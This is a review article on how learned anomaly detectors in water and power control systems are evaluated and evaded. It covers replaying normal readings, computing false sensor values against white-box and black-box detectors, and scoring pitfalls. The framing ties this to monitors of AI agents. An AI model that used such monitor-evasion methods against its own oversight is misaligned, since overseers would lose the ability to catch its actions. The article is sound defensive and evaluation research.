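# Adversarial evasion of learned anomaly detectors in industrial control systems, and what it shows about monitoring AI agents

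## How does a learned detector watch a power or water plant?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as water treatment or a power grid. A learned detector is a model trained on data from such a system. It scores new data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because the detector works only from data, an attacker who can alter the data may be able to hide from it. Researchers have spent roughly a decade testing when that works, mostly on small research plants, recorded data and simulations. Their results matter to people who run water and power systems, and also to companies that run AI agents, because those companies use broadly similar learned monitors to catch misbehavior.

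### From the sensor to the detector

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the control loop, the building block of a plant. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, pump or breaker. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that repeats this cycle every few milliseconds. A supervisory system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects readings from many controllers, shows them to operators, and sends the operators' new targets back to the controllers. A database called the historian stores the readings.

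The detector comes at the end of this chain. *FEVA-ICS*, a 2026 benchmark of such detectors by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement, in which the SCADA system listens passively and feeds process data to the detector at a fixed interval. The detector receives only relayed data, so anyone who controls the sensor, the cable, the PLC or the SCADA server can make the data differ from what is in the tank. The detector is also slow compared with the plant. A PLC finishes a cycle in milliseconds, while the historian may keep one record a second or even one an hour, so a cause and its effects can end up in the same record, with their order lost.

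Plants add a detector because the messages themselves are hard to secure on old equipment. Many industrial protocols have no authentication at any level, according to NIST, and most have no built-in integrity check, so a device using them cannot distinguish a genuine reading from a forged one. Fixing this in place is slow and expensive because engineers have to test every software change against the process it controls, and some vendors decline to write patches for old products. Many of the devices also lack the processing power to run security software. A detector that only listens to the messages can be added without changing any of these devices.

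Instead of a learned detector, office networks conventionally use a tool that matches traffic against known attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) argue in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* that this suits industrial plants badly, because so few attacks on them are known. One of those attacks, Stuxnet, also shows why an operator's screen is weak evidence. The worm, which hit Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, sent malicious commands to the equipment while replaying valid-looking data to the SCADA system that operators watch.

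Vendors already sell learned detectors, as Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published joint guidance on AI in such plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. SecurityWeek reported that the uses it covers include anomaly detection, both at the PLC level and in the analysis of SCADA data.

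### Network traffic and physical measurements

Some detectors read network traffic. They learn which devices exchange messages, over which protocols and how often, and they raise an alarm when that pattern changes. Typical triggers in NIST's list are an unauthorised device, an unexpected port or unusually heavy traffic. Other detectors read the physical measurements inside the messages, such as levels, flows, pressures and valve positions, and check them against how the plant should physically behave. If a valve opens, for example, the level in the tank it feeds should rise. If it doesn't, the detector raises an alarm, but the alarm alone doesn't show whether someone has falsified a reading or something has broken.

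The two kinds of detector have different blind spots. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and looks around leaves traces on the network but not in the water measurements. A false reading from a doctored sensor can show up as a physical inconsistency, but it travels in an ordinary network message. Power grids have long used their own version of the physical check, called state estimation, which computes the most likely voltages and angles from many overlapping measurements.

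Both kinds of data can come from the same network cable. For *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues recorded more than 200 gigabytes of traffic at a large working water facility in the United States with 106 PLCs. They used the packets to reconstruct how each stored value changed over time. About 91.5% of the signals never changed, another 5.3% jumped between discrete values, and only 3.2% varied continuously, as a tank level does. A physical detector at a real site may therefore have only a small number of informative signals among thousands. Most public datasets contain no network traffic, which helps explain why so much of the research concerns physical detectors.

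### Four ways to score a reading

Before any model runs, engineers rescale the readings, cut the stream into short windows of time, and sometimes convert it into frequencies. Slow attacks stand out better in the frequency data, but Kravchik and Shabtai warn that short ones become harder to find. Detector designs differ mainly in what they compare a new reading with. Suppose that a tank's inlet valve is open, its outlet pump is off, and the level sensor reports a flat line.

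A *supervised classifier* learns from records people have labelled "normal" or "attack". It can be a decision tree, a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between the two groups) or a neural network. It commonly outputs a probability of attack for each new record, and the alarm sounds when that probability passes a set value such as 0.5. It will flag the flat tank if the training data held something similar, but there is no particular reason to expect an alarm if nobody has recorded an attack like this one. Labelled attacks on real plants are scarce, so many designs learn from normal operation alone and treat large departures from it as suspect.

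*Prediction* is the most intuitive of these. The model forecasts the next readings from those so far. The difference between the forecast and the sensor's reading is the residual, and a separate rule determines when residuals trigger an alarm. The forecasting model can be simple. An autoregressive model computes the next value of a signal as a weighted sum of its recent values. A linear state-space model also uses the controller's commands, so it can account for a valve opening. Neural networks make forecasts using more flexible functions of many signals at once. In the tank example, the forecast rises while the reading stays flat, so the residual grows.

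Detection depends on how far ahead the model forecasts and which signals it uses. When Kravchik and Shabtai modelled each signal separately, the forecast tended to follow the recent past, so the detector mainly caught abrupt changes. Forecasting further ahead exposed more attacks but also produced more false alarms. Modelling signals together, from one PLC or several related PLCs, worked better because the network could learn how the signals depend on each other.

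Their alarm rule shows the steps between a residual and an alarm:

1. For each signal, take the absolute residual and divide it by the largest residual that the same signal produced on the training data. A noisy flow meter and a steady level gauge then share one scale.
2. Take the largest of these ratios across all signals.
3. Raise an alarm if that number stays above a threshold τ throughout a window of w time steps, so that one stray reading does not count.
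4. Choose τ and w by running the detector on attack-free data and keeping the false alarms under an agreed maximum, with a preference for low τ and short w.

The defender sets the threshold based on how many false alarms the operators will tolerate, not on how large a deviation is dangerous.

*Reconstruction* detectors rebuild the current readings instead of forecasting the next ones. One type is the autoencoder, a neural network in which an encoder compresses the readings into a smaller set of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the readings from that set. In Kravchik and Shabtai's best version, the compressed form was half the size of the input. Because the network cannot copy its whole input into the smaller set, it has to learn regularities in the training data, such as the level rising when the inlet is open and the outlet is stopped. It rebuilds readings that break these regularities inaccurately,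 and the size of the error is the anomaly score. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method, does this linearly by projecting the readings onto a few directions that explain most of their variation, then projecting them back.

*Distance and density methods* treat each record as a point in a space with one dimension per signal, where normal operation fills certain regions. Distance methods score a new point by how far it lies from those regions, for example by its distance to the nearest normal points or to the centre of the nearest cluster. Density methods measure how sparse the points around it are. Isolation forests, a related method, count the random cuts needed to separate a point from all the others, and give a higher anomaly score to points that need fewer cuts. The flat tank's valve, pump and level readings form an odd combination over time, so they should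 land in an empty region if the engineers gave the model a window of time. They would look normal to a model that sees only a single instant, because a half-full tank with an open valve is ordinary.

When a model produces one residual per signal, the operator also learns roughly where to look. For an attack on an inlet valve in a test plant, Kravchik and Shabtai's detector flagged the valve, the flow through it, the tank level and a pump. This narrows the problem to one part of the plant but does not identify the first cause, and Kravchik and Shabtai doubt that historian data alone can do so in general.

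### A worked example

Take a tank with a base of 10 square metres. Water flows in at 0.05 cubic metres a second and out at 0.03. The net gain is 0.02 cubic metres a second, and spread over 10 square metres it should lift the level by 0.002 metres, or 2 mm, every second. This is the mass-balance equation that Urbina and colleagues used for a real tank:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area

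Now suppose the sensor reports a rise of only 1.2 mm a second, so the residual is 0.8 mm for each second between readings. If the detector takes a reading every ten seconds, the model forecasts a rise of 20 mm from the last reported level, the sensor reports a rise of 12 mm, and the residual is 8 mm.

Is 8 mm enough for an alarm? Under the simplest rule the detector compares each residual with a fixed threshold and then discards it. Set the threshold at 10 mm, to allow for ripples on the surface, and a sensor that is wrong by 8 mm at every reading will never trigger it. The cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM) carries the evidence forward:

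S = max(0, previous S + |residual| − b)

Here b is an allowance for ordinary noise. Suppose b is 3 mm and the alarm sounds when the sum S goes above 20 mm. Each residual of 8 mm then adds 5 mm to S.

| Reading | Residual (mm) | S (mm) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | no |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | no |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | no |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | no (not above 20) |
| 5 | 8 | 25 | yes |

The alarm comes after 50 seconds, when the water has risen 100 mm and the sensor has reported a rise of 60 mm. After an alarm, the sum S resets to zero. Residuals smaller than b reduce S, so ordinary noise does not build up into an alarm over time, but this also means the rule tolerates a steady error of up to b per reading.

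Urbina and colleagues compared a rule that judges each residual on its own with one that uses a cumulative sum. They tested both on a room-sized water treatment plant, with each threshold set to give a false-alarm probability of 0.01. Both rules caught an attack that falsified the acidity sensor, but only the cumulative sum caught an attack on the pump that doses the acid. The great majority of the earlier work they surveyed judged each residual on its own. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues also used a cumulative-sum detector on a water treatment system, and linked two stages of the process so that a problem in one could show up downstream in the other.

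### What false alarms cost

Three numbers summarise how a detector does on test data. Recall is the share of real attacks, or of attack moments, that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. In the comparison by Kravchik and Shabtai, an earlier neural network reached a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.678, for an F1 of 0.803. Almost all of its alarms were real, but it missed about a third of the attack moments. Their own PCA detector had lower precision (0.92) but higher recall (0.841), for an F1 of 0.879. Several common ways of computing such scores make a detector look better than it is.

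Lowering the threshold raises recall, but lowering it until the detector misses no attacks would produce too many false alarms. A detector that gives one score a second gives 86,400 a day. If 0.1% of the scores in normal operation cross the threshold, the operators get about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes, and about 31,500 a year. If the plant suffers one attack in that year and the detector catches it, the operators have to pick out the one real alarm from all the false ones. High scores tend to come in runs, so there would be fewer separate interruptions, but not few enough to make a 0.1% false alarm rate acceptable.

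Urbina and colleagues think the percentage is also misleading because it depends on how often the detector makes a decision, which the designer can choose. They prefer the average time between false alarms, measured by running the detector without attacks and dividing the duration by the number of alarms. They considered an average of 170 minutes tolerable for their own tank. That is still eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank, and the estimate rests on roughly three alarms because the attack-free run lasted eight hours. At a site with a hundred PLCs, operators would struggle to handle the false alarms if every tank used the same setting.

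Many sites have no permanent staff, and NIST advises operators to let some alarms sound earlier so that someone has time to get there. Sounding an alarm earlier requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms.

A plant's normal behaviour also changes as pumps wear, seasons change and operators alter their routines, so a model trained on last year's data gradually goes out of date. CISA lists this drift among the significant risks of using AI in such plants. One remedy is to retrain the model, and another is to drop the signals whose behaviour shifts most, as Kravchik and Shabtai did with twelve signals from one test plant. Dropping signals reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses any attack that shows up only in those signals. An attack is observable only if the data the detector reads contains some trace of it, and no choice of model or threshold can make up for a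 missing trace.

### The public test data

Utilities seldom publish recordings of their plants, let alone recordings of attacks on them, so most experiments on water systems use three public datasets, which Kravchik and Shabtai describe. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) comes from a scaled-down but fully working six-stage treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. WADI comes from a scaled-down distribution network, built by the same group, that supplies consumer tanks. BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) began as a competition between seven teams, and its data comes from a simulated system with seven storage tanks, eleven pumps, five valves and nine PLCs.

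| Dataset | Source of the data | Signals | Interval | Normal data for training | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Physical test plant | 51 | 1 second | 7 days | 36, over 4 days |
| WADI | Physical test network | 126 | 1 second | about 14 days | 16 |
| BATADAL | Simulation | 43 | 1 hour | 365 days | 7, over 87 days |

The attackers in SWaT mostly did not try to hide the physical changes they caused, while those in WADI hid some of the effects. In BATADAL, some attacks replay readings from normal days to hide the tampering in the SCADA data. Kravchik and Shabtai's neural networks still found all seven BATADAL attacks, because other signals that depended on the tampered ones had not been replayed. But replaying old data is meant to fool a human operator, and none of the three datasets, as published, contains an attack designed to fool a learned detector.

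The simulated BATADAL data is also suspiciously consistent. Many SWaT signals behave differently in the training and attack recordings, for reasons that may be unrelated to the attacks, whereas only one BATADAL signal differed notably. Results from BATADAL alone therefore deserve somewhat less weight.

### What an attacker can change and know

Researchers who study attacks on the detector itself divide them by timing. *Evasion* alters what a trained detector reads so that it misses an attack, while *poisoning* corrupts the data a detector learns from so that it misses attacks later. Instead of hiding an attack, an attacker might trigger so many false alarms that operators stop responding, which Ghosh and colleagues call inducing alert fatigue.

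Attackers also differ in how much they know about the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai, following earlier work on adversarial machine learning, divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the signals the model uses, the type of model, and its learned parameters. A *white-box* attacker knows all four. A *grey-box* attacker lacks at least one, and may build a stand-in model from similar data, hoping that inputs that fool it will also fool the original. A *black-box* attacker has no specific knowledge of any of the four and can only make educated guesses. Some black-box studies also give the attacker *oracle access*, the ability to submit inputs to the detector and see whether it raises an alarm. This is a considerable power for someone outside the plant, and it is often not apparent from the label "black-box".

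Zizzo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector's internals and also has an accurate model of how the water system changes over time, except for the random noise in each measurement. They concede that this is a significant requirement. Someone with a copy of a vendor's detector might not know how a particular plant behaves, and a disgruntled engineer might know the plant but not the detector.

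The attacker's access matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. In some experiments, the attacker alters only the data sent to the detector, while the PLC receives different data. In others, including those of Kravchik and Shabtai, the PLC and the detector receive the same false readings. The second attack is harder because the same readings must both disrupt the process and stay close to the detector's predictions. Two papers can both report a "white-box evasion attack" and reach different results simply because they give the attacker different access.

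Finally, an *adaptive* attacker knows which defence is in place and adjusts to it. Urbina and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which the attacker knows the model, the alarm rule and the threshold, and designs a new attack whenever the defender changes any of them. Recall against such an attacker is zero by definition, so they instead measure how far the attacker can push the process in a given time without raising an alarm, and weigh that against the average time between false alarms.

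## How good are these detectors when nobody is trying to deceive them?

To measure how much an attack weakens a detector, researchers first need to know what the detector catches when nobody tampers with its data. Published scores are a poor guide to this. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) argue in *A False Sense of Security?* that the detection rates above 99% reported for some industrial detectors can mislead the people who rely on them. Much of the problem comes from how researchers split the data, choose the threshold and count a detection.

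### Splitting the data

A plant that stores one record a second produces long runs of nearly identical records. If a researcher shuffles them and puts a random 80% in the training set, about 96% of the test records will have at least one immediate neighbour, a second earlier or later, in the training data. A classifier can then score well by recognising near-copies, which won't help it with next month's data. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that F1 on power-grid data fell from 0.96 to 0.88 when the test data was recorded later than the training data.

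Shuffling also puts the same kinds of attack in both the training and test data. Kus and colleagues tested how much this matters with a dataset from a small gas pipeline, which has one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The dataset contains 274,628 network packets. About 22% of them belong to attacks, which fall into 35 types and seven categories. The researchers used a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), a support vector machine and a neural network that processes sequences. All three are supervised classifiers whose published results others had already reproduced. The researchers removed one category of attack at a time from the training data and measured how much of that category each classifier still caught.

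The random forest's recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2% on malicious commands that change a parameter, and the neural network's fell from 90.3% to 6.3% on those that change the state of a device. The one exception was attacks that used malicious function codes. Both models still caught almost all of these, probably because another category left in the training data also used codes that never appear in normal operation. Precision barely changed in any of these tests, so it did not reveal the problem.

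The individual attack types help explain the losses. Three of them send random pressure readings. When the researchers left one of these three out of training, the classifiers still caught it if its readings were far out of range, but they mostly missed the type whose readings stayed within the plant's normal limits.

A second experiment tested whether the classifiers had learned anything more general about attacks. The random forest caught 55.0% of the more complex false readings when it was trained only on simple ones. Adding the five other categories to its training data, but still no complex false readings, raised this only to 55.8%. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly learned to recognize signatures of particular attacks, which older signature-matching tools do with hand-written rules.

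This result comes from one very small plant and three classifiers, all trained on labelled attacks. It doesn't carry over directly to detectors that learn from normal operation alone, although Kus and colleagues note that those generally have lower detection rates and more false alarms. It does matter for evasion experiments on supervised detectors, because if recall collapses when an attacker alters the data, some of the loss may come from the attack being unfamiliar rather than from the attacker's skill. A fair baseline would include unfamiliar attacks that are not designed to evade detection.

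### Choosing the threshold

Researchers can also try many thresholds and report the one that gives the best F1 on the labelled test attacks. Operators can't do this, because the attacks they need to catch haven't happened yet. Using separate validation data helps only if the split follows time order. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) pools the SWaT records without regard to time order for ten of its eleven detectors, then sets the thresholds on labelled attacks. The test set can therefore include other seconds of the same attacks used to set the thresholds.

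Kravchik and Shabtai did something milder on SWaT, where they got better results by scaling the residuals with the mean and standard deviation of the test recording instead of the training recording. This needs no attack labels, and they defend it as a common way to compensate for drift. A working plant could do the same if it used only readings that had already arrived.

### Counting a detection

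The largest distortion comes from a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any single moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. This is reasonable in that one timely alarm may be all the operators need, but it also means a detector can get full credit for an attack from one lucky alarm.

Suppose a test recording lasts 10,000 seconds and contains one 1,000-second attack. If a "detector" ignores the data and raises the alarm at 100 random seconds, on average 10 of those alarms will fall inside the attack and 90 outside.

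| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds counted as found | 10 | 1,000 |
| False alarms, in seconds | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The result depends on how long the attack lasts. If a detector flags a random share *p* of all moments, its chance of flagging at least one moment in an attack of *L* moments is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With one moment per second and *p* at 1%, that chance is about 45% for a one-minute attack and over 99.99% for a 1,000-second one. The attacks in SWaT last about 25 minutes on average, so they are very easy to hit by accident.

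*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed this on real benchmarks. On SWaT, a random score reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it, using thresholds picked on the test data. A detector that raised an alarm at every second would also score about 0.22 without point adjustment, because roughly 12% of the records belong to attacks. F1 scores on SWaT should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.22, or about 0.97 with point adjustment.

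The rule also raises the scores of real detectors. In a worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment lifts a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. The rule can also hide the effect of an evasion attack. In the earlier example, an attacker who suppressed nine of the ten correct alarms would leave the adjusted F1 at 0.96, because the rule gives full credit for the one that remains.

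Researchers have since proposed several replacements. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes a rule that counts each attack once, however long it lasts, and another that gives no credit for detections that come too late. A third, PA%K, gives credit for the whole interval only if the detector flags more than K per cent of it. Among reconstruction-based detectors in plants, scoring whole intervals instead of single moments can change which detector ranks first, as well as the scores themselves.

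Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors could also exploit the newer measures, using six benchmarks that did not include plant data. A random detector succeeded on a data series if it reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single attempt, random detectors succeeded on at most 11% of the series under the weakest measure, affiliation-F1, which is based on how close in time the alarms are to the attacks, and on at most 2% under PA%K. Lyu then allowed several random attempts and kept the best. Under affiliation-F1, random detectors succeeded on a quarter of the series after three attempts and on 98% after 41, while PA%K remained hard to exploit on nearly all the benchmarks. A researcher who trains a model dozens of times and publishes the best run gets some of the same benefit.

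One remedy is to subtract what chance would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) takes this correction from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) ÷ (maximum score − expected random score)

Applied to point-adjusted F1 on SWaT, an impressive-looking 0.98 would become (0.98 − 0.969) ÷ (1 − 0.969), or about 0.35.

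### The scores that remain

Recent results are well short of 99%. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, with a recall of 0.766 on SWaT. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, a broader comparison of neural networks, reports a best F1 of 0.509 on SWaT and 0.620 on BATADAL. Some models in that study were nearly perfect on network-traffic datasets, so a high average across datasets can hide weak results on the physical-process datasets.

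It's hard to tell how much of the gap between F1 scores of 0.832 and 0.509 on SWaT comes from the detectors, because the data split, the threshold and the scoring rule can each change F1 by a similar amount. The safest baseline for an evasion experiment is the same detector's score in the same test without evasion.

Published scores have also been hard to reproduce. Kus and colleagues wanted to include more detectors, so they contacted the teams behind four recent papers. They received one reply, which was negative, and their own versions of the detectors could not match the published results. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, rebuilt another detector from its paper and got comparable results on BATADAL, but could not reproduce the published results on SWaT and WADI.

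It is also unclear whether more complex models are worth using. For reconstruction-based detectors, performance depends little on the type of neural network, and many published models are larger than they need to be. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) finds that the field favours complex methods with little justification, and presents lightweight ones that work well. *Comparison of Industrial Control System Anomaly Detection Methods* (2024) reached a similar result with a model of an industrial autoclave (a pressurised oven), where simple methods did very well but changing environmental conditions caused significant problems.

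### What the labelled attacks contain

Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers that proposed industrial detectors and found that each paper used only 1.3 datasets on average. The quirks of a few recordings therefore strongly influence what researchers in the field believe.

Some of those quirks are plain errors. According to SWaT's documentation, some attacks did not work as intended, yet most papers still count them as attacks. A detector that correctly raises no alarm when nothing has happened therefore loses recall. Some of the recorded start and end times are also wrong. WADI's weakness is different. It contains only 15 continuous attack intervals, so a detector that misses three has missed a fifth of them. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* lists three as deliberately faint, with changes smaller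 than one standard deviation of the plant's ordinary noise.

In June 2026, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, examined what attacks look like in SWaT, WADI and HAI, a dataset from a test plant that couples real equipment to a simulation. They cut the recordings into windows of 60 samples and measured five properties in each:

- drift, the slope of the best-fitting line multiplied by how well that line fits
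- spikes, the largest jump between consecutive readings
- oscillation, the share of steps at which a signal reverses direction
- repetition, the strongest correlation between a signal and its own values 5 to 30 samples earlier
- switching, the number of times an actuator changes state

For each window they kept the 95th percentile across all signals, so that an attack on a few sensors would register but a single faulty sensor would not. The table gives the median for normal windows, then for attack windows.

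| Property | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.003 → 0.001 | 0.004 → 0.005 | 0.023 → 0.059 |
| Spikes | 0.216 → 0.032 | 0.116 → 0.140 | 1.732 → 2.150 |
| Oscillation | 0.363 → 0.454 | 0.119 → 0.119 | 0.644 → 0.631 |
| Repetition | 0.906 → 0.795 | 0.938 → 0.938 | 0.945 → 0.948 |

In HAI, attacks make the plant's signals drift and jump more. In SWaT, the typical jump shrinks to about a seventh of its normal size during attacks, a pattern that Kampourakis and colleagues associate with frozen sensor readings. A detector tuned on SWaT may therefore be good at noticing signals that change less than usual and poor at noticing other kinds of attack. WADI's attack windows look much like its normal ones. Its median for repetition is 0.938 with or without an attack, so the repetition that the paper describes as dominant seems to come from the plant rather than the attacks. The median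 for switching is zero in all three datasets, so they probably contain few examples of an attacker rapidly toggling pumps or valves.

Kampourakis and colleagues also trained a random forest to separate attack windows from normal ones, and then to classify each attack window by its dominant property. On SWaT, its F1 score, averaged over the classes, fell from 85% on the first task to 38% on the second. As they stress, this doesn't prove that the first score hid missed attacks, because the second task is harder and its labels come from their own rule of thumb. They checked the labels of 60 windows by eye and agreed with 98%, but the checkers had also designed the method.

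### Detectors in working plants

Public evidence from working plants consists mainly of surveys and interviews. In *2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity*, a survey by the security training organisation SANS, only 10% of respondents were using AI to secure their industrial systems. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect such systems and also found that AI-based detection is not commonly used. The barriers included limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology.

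Practitioners also told them that diagnosing the cause of an alarm is often harder than raising it. Learned detectors help little with diagnosis, as the same three researchers noted in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024). F1 doesn't measure whether a detector's explanations are useful, so its score can improve for years without its alarms becoming easier to act on.

False alarms are the other difficulty, and precision measured in the laboratory is badly misleading. The detector with an F1 of 0.832 and a recall of 0.766 on SWaT must have had a precision of about 91%. If attacks made up 12% of its test records, it raised false alarms on about 1% of the normal ones. In a plant that suffers one 25-minute attack a year, its precision would fall to about 0.35% at the same false alarm rate, because attacks are so much rarer.

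Even that estimate may be optimistic, because it assumes that a real plant behaves as steadily as the test plant. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a simulation of detectors that monitor the timing of network messages. Over a cable, the gaps between messages varied by less than half a millisecond. Over a wireless link with interference, they varied by more than 1.4 milliseconds, enough to trigger false alarms in products on the market.

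Fung and colleagues recommend that vendors run interactive pilot projects with the people who would use the detector, mainly to build trust. A pilot that ran for several months would also let the plant measure the detector's false alarm rate on its own site.

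## Can detectors in water systems be evaded?

In most published experiments on water systems, attackers can evade the detector as long as they can change what it reads without changing what the controllers read. In one study, the controllers received the same false data as the detector, and the attacker usually had to give up the intended damage to stay hidden.

The experiments start with attacks on the process, such as running a pump until a tank is empty. The detector would normally catch most of these attacks. The researchers then add false readings and measure how much of the attack the detector still flags.

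### Replaying normal readings

The simplest way to hide an attack is to replay sensor readings recorded during normal operation, as Stuxnet did. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina et al., 2020) tests both replayed readings and false readings newly computed by the attacker against an autoencoder trained only on normal operation. The detector averages the squared reconstruction errors across all sensors and over a short window of time, and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

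The experiments used data from 82 WADI sensors. They also used 43 signals from a new run of the BATADAL simulation, because the published version already contains replayed readings. The attacker altered readings on their way from the PLCs to the SCADA system, so the PLCs still used the true values. The table gives the detector's recall. Without evasion, the detector raised false alarms at about 1% of normal moments.

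| What the attacker does | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replays every sensor | 0 | 0.07 |
| Replays one PLC's sensors | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box, alters any sensor | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| White-box, alters one PLC's sensors | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box, alters any sensor | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Black-box, alters one PLC's sensors | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Black-box, reads and alters only one PLC's sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

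An attacker who replays recorded readings from every sensor hides almost everything without knowing anything about the detector. Replaying only some of the sensors can make the attack easier to detect. In one set of BATADAL tests, a partial replay raised average recall above 0.60, and recall dropped only when the attacker replayed 40 of the 43 signals. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the signals.

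Replay can fail because the sensor readings in a plant depend on each other. Suppose an attacker forces a tank's outlet pump on and replays yesterday's level readings, which show the tank filling. The flow meter on the outlet, which the attacker doesn't control, shows a high outflow. Either reading would be ordinary on its own, but the autoencoder has learned that they don't occur together, so it reconstructs them poorly and the error grows. Without the replay, the falling level and the high outflow would at least have been consistent. If the attacker replays every sensor, all the readings come from the same real day and are consistent again.

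The 95% figure is less general than it sounds. On WADI, replaying three or more sensors lowered recall. Even on BATADAL, replaying the sensors of a single PLC cut recall to 0.36. The tests that backfired replayed the signals a white-box attacker had altered most often, so those signals may have come from different parts of the network. The sensors of one PLC monitor the same part of the process, so replaying them all probably keeps their readings fairly consistent.

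### How few sensors are enough

Computing false readings to suit the detector works better than replaying old ones. On WADI, a white-box attacker reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering 4 of the 82 sensors. Altering all 82 reduced it only to 0.07. This is probably partly because the detector averages squared errors, so one sensor with an error of 1 adds as much to the score as a hundred sensors with errors of 0.1. If an attack causes large errors in only a few sensors, those sensors account for most of the score.

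In some tests, Erba and colleagues used hindsight to pick the most useful sensors for each attack and gave the attacker those. But the white-box attacker did about as well on WADI when limited to the sensors of one PLC, which is a more natural restriction.

The black-box attacker had recordings of normal operation and knew only that the detector was a deep-learning reconstruction model. Without oracle access, the attacker still reduced recall to 0.14 on BATADAL and 0.31 on WADI. With only 5% of the normal data, the attack cut recall on BATADAL to 0.22. For the same test on WADI, the paper gives 0.24 in the main text and 0.50 in an appendix, so it's unclear how much data an attacker would need there.

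Zizzo and colleagues gave their attacker the harder task of preventing any alarm throughout an attack on SWaT. Their detector used a recurrent neural network to forecast each signal's next reading and kept a running sum of each signal's residuals. The attacker could alter individual sensor readings before they reached the detector, knew the detector's internals, and had an accurate model of the plant.

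| | 12 continuous sensors | 26 signals, including pumps and valves |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the detector caught, out of 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Caught attacks that the attacker then hid | 23 | 27 |
| Signals altered, on average | 2.87 | 3.74 |

The three failures came from sensor noise that the attacker couldn't predict. Replay did much worse here too, needing 10.26 of the 26 signals on average and failing to hide six attacks. When the attacker could replay only the continuous sensors, replay hid two attacks, because the untouched pump and valve states revealed the others.

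Attacks that raised alarms on more sensors required altering more sensors to hide. With the 12 continuous sensors, hiding an attack that had raised alarms on six or more of them required altering 5.63 on average, compared with 1.4 for the other attacks. In one case, false readings from a single level sensor suppressed alarms on four signals. This is possible because the detector forecasts each signal from the recent readings of all of them, so a false level reading also changes the forecast for an accurate flow meter. An attacker who knows the detector can therefore exploit the same learned correlations that expose a careless replay.

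Erba and colleagues also tested their attack on the physical WADI plant, where they manipulated the actuators in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations without concealment and none with it. The plant and the manipulations were real, but the researchers simulated the interception of the sensor data and let the attacker alter every sensor's readings. The trial is good evidence that an attacker can compute false readings as fast as the plant produces real ones, but much weaker evidence that an intruder could gain the access needed to use them.

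### Do the detectors learn physics?

Researchers often describe these detectors as learning the physical behaviour of a plant. A detector that had learned this should easily catch a false signal that breaks the laws of physics. *No Need to Know Physics* tests this on four detectors from leading security conferences. None of them uses deep learning, since Erba and colleagues had already examined detectors that do. The attacker has no model of the plant and alters data between the controllers and the detector.

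Three of the four detectors missed attacks hidden behind crude false signals, and one withstood them. Even a constant value could bring recall to 0.0. A human operator could have spotted the false signals that the detectors missed, although the detectors are supposed to catch what operators overlook.

The paper separates three things that a detector might check:

- *Spatial consistency* means that related sensors agree. If an attacker replays old footage from a security camera in a public square, anyone with a second view of the square can see that the weather doesn't match.
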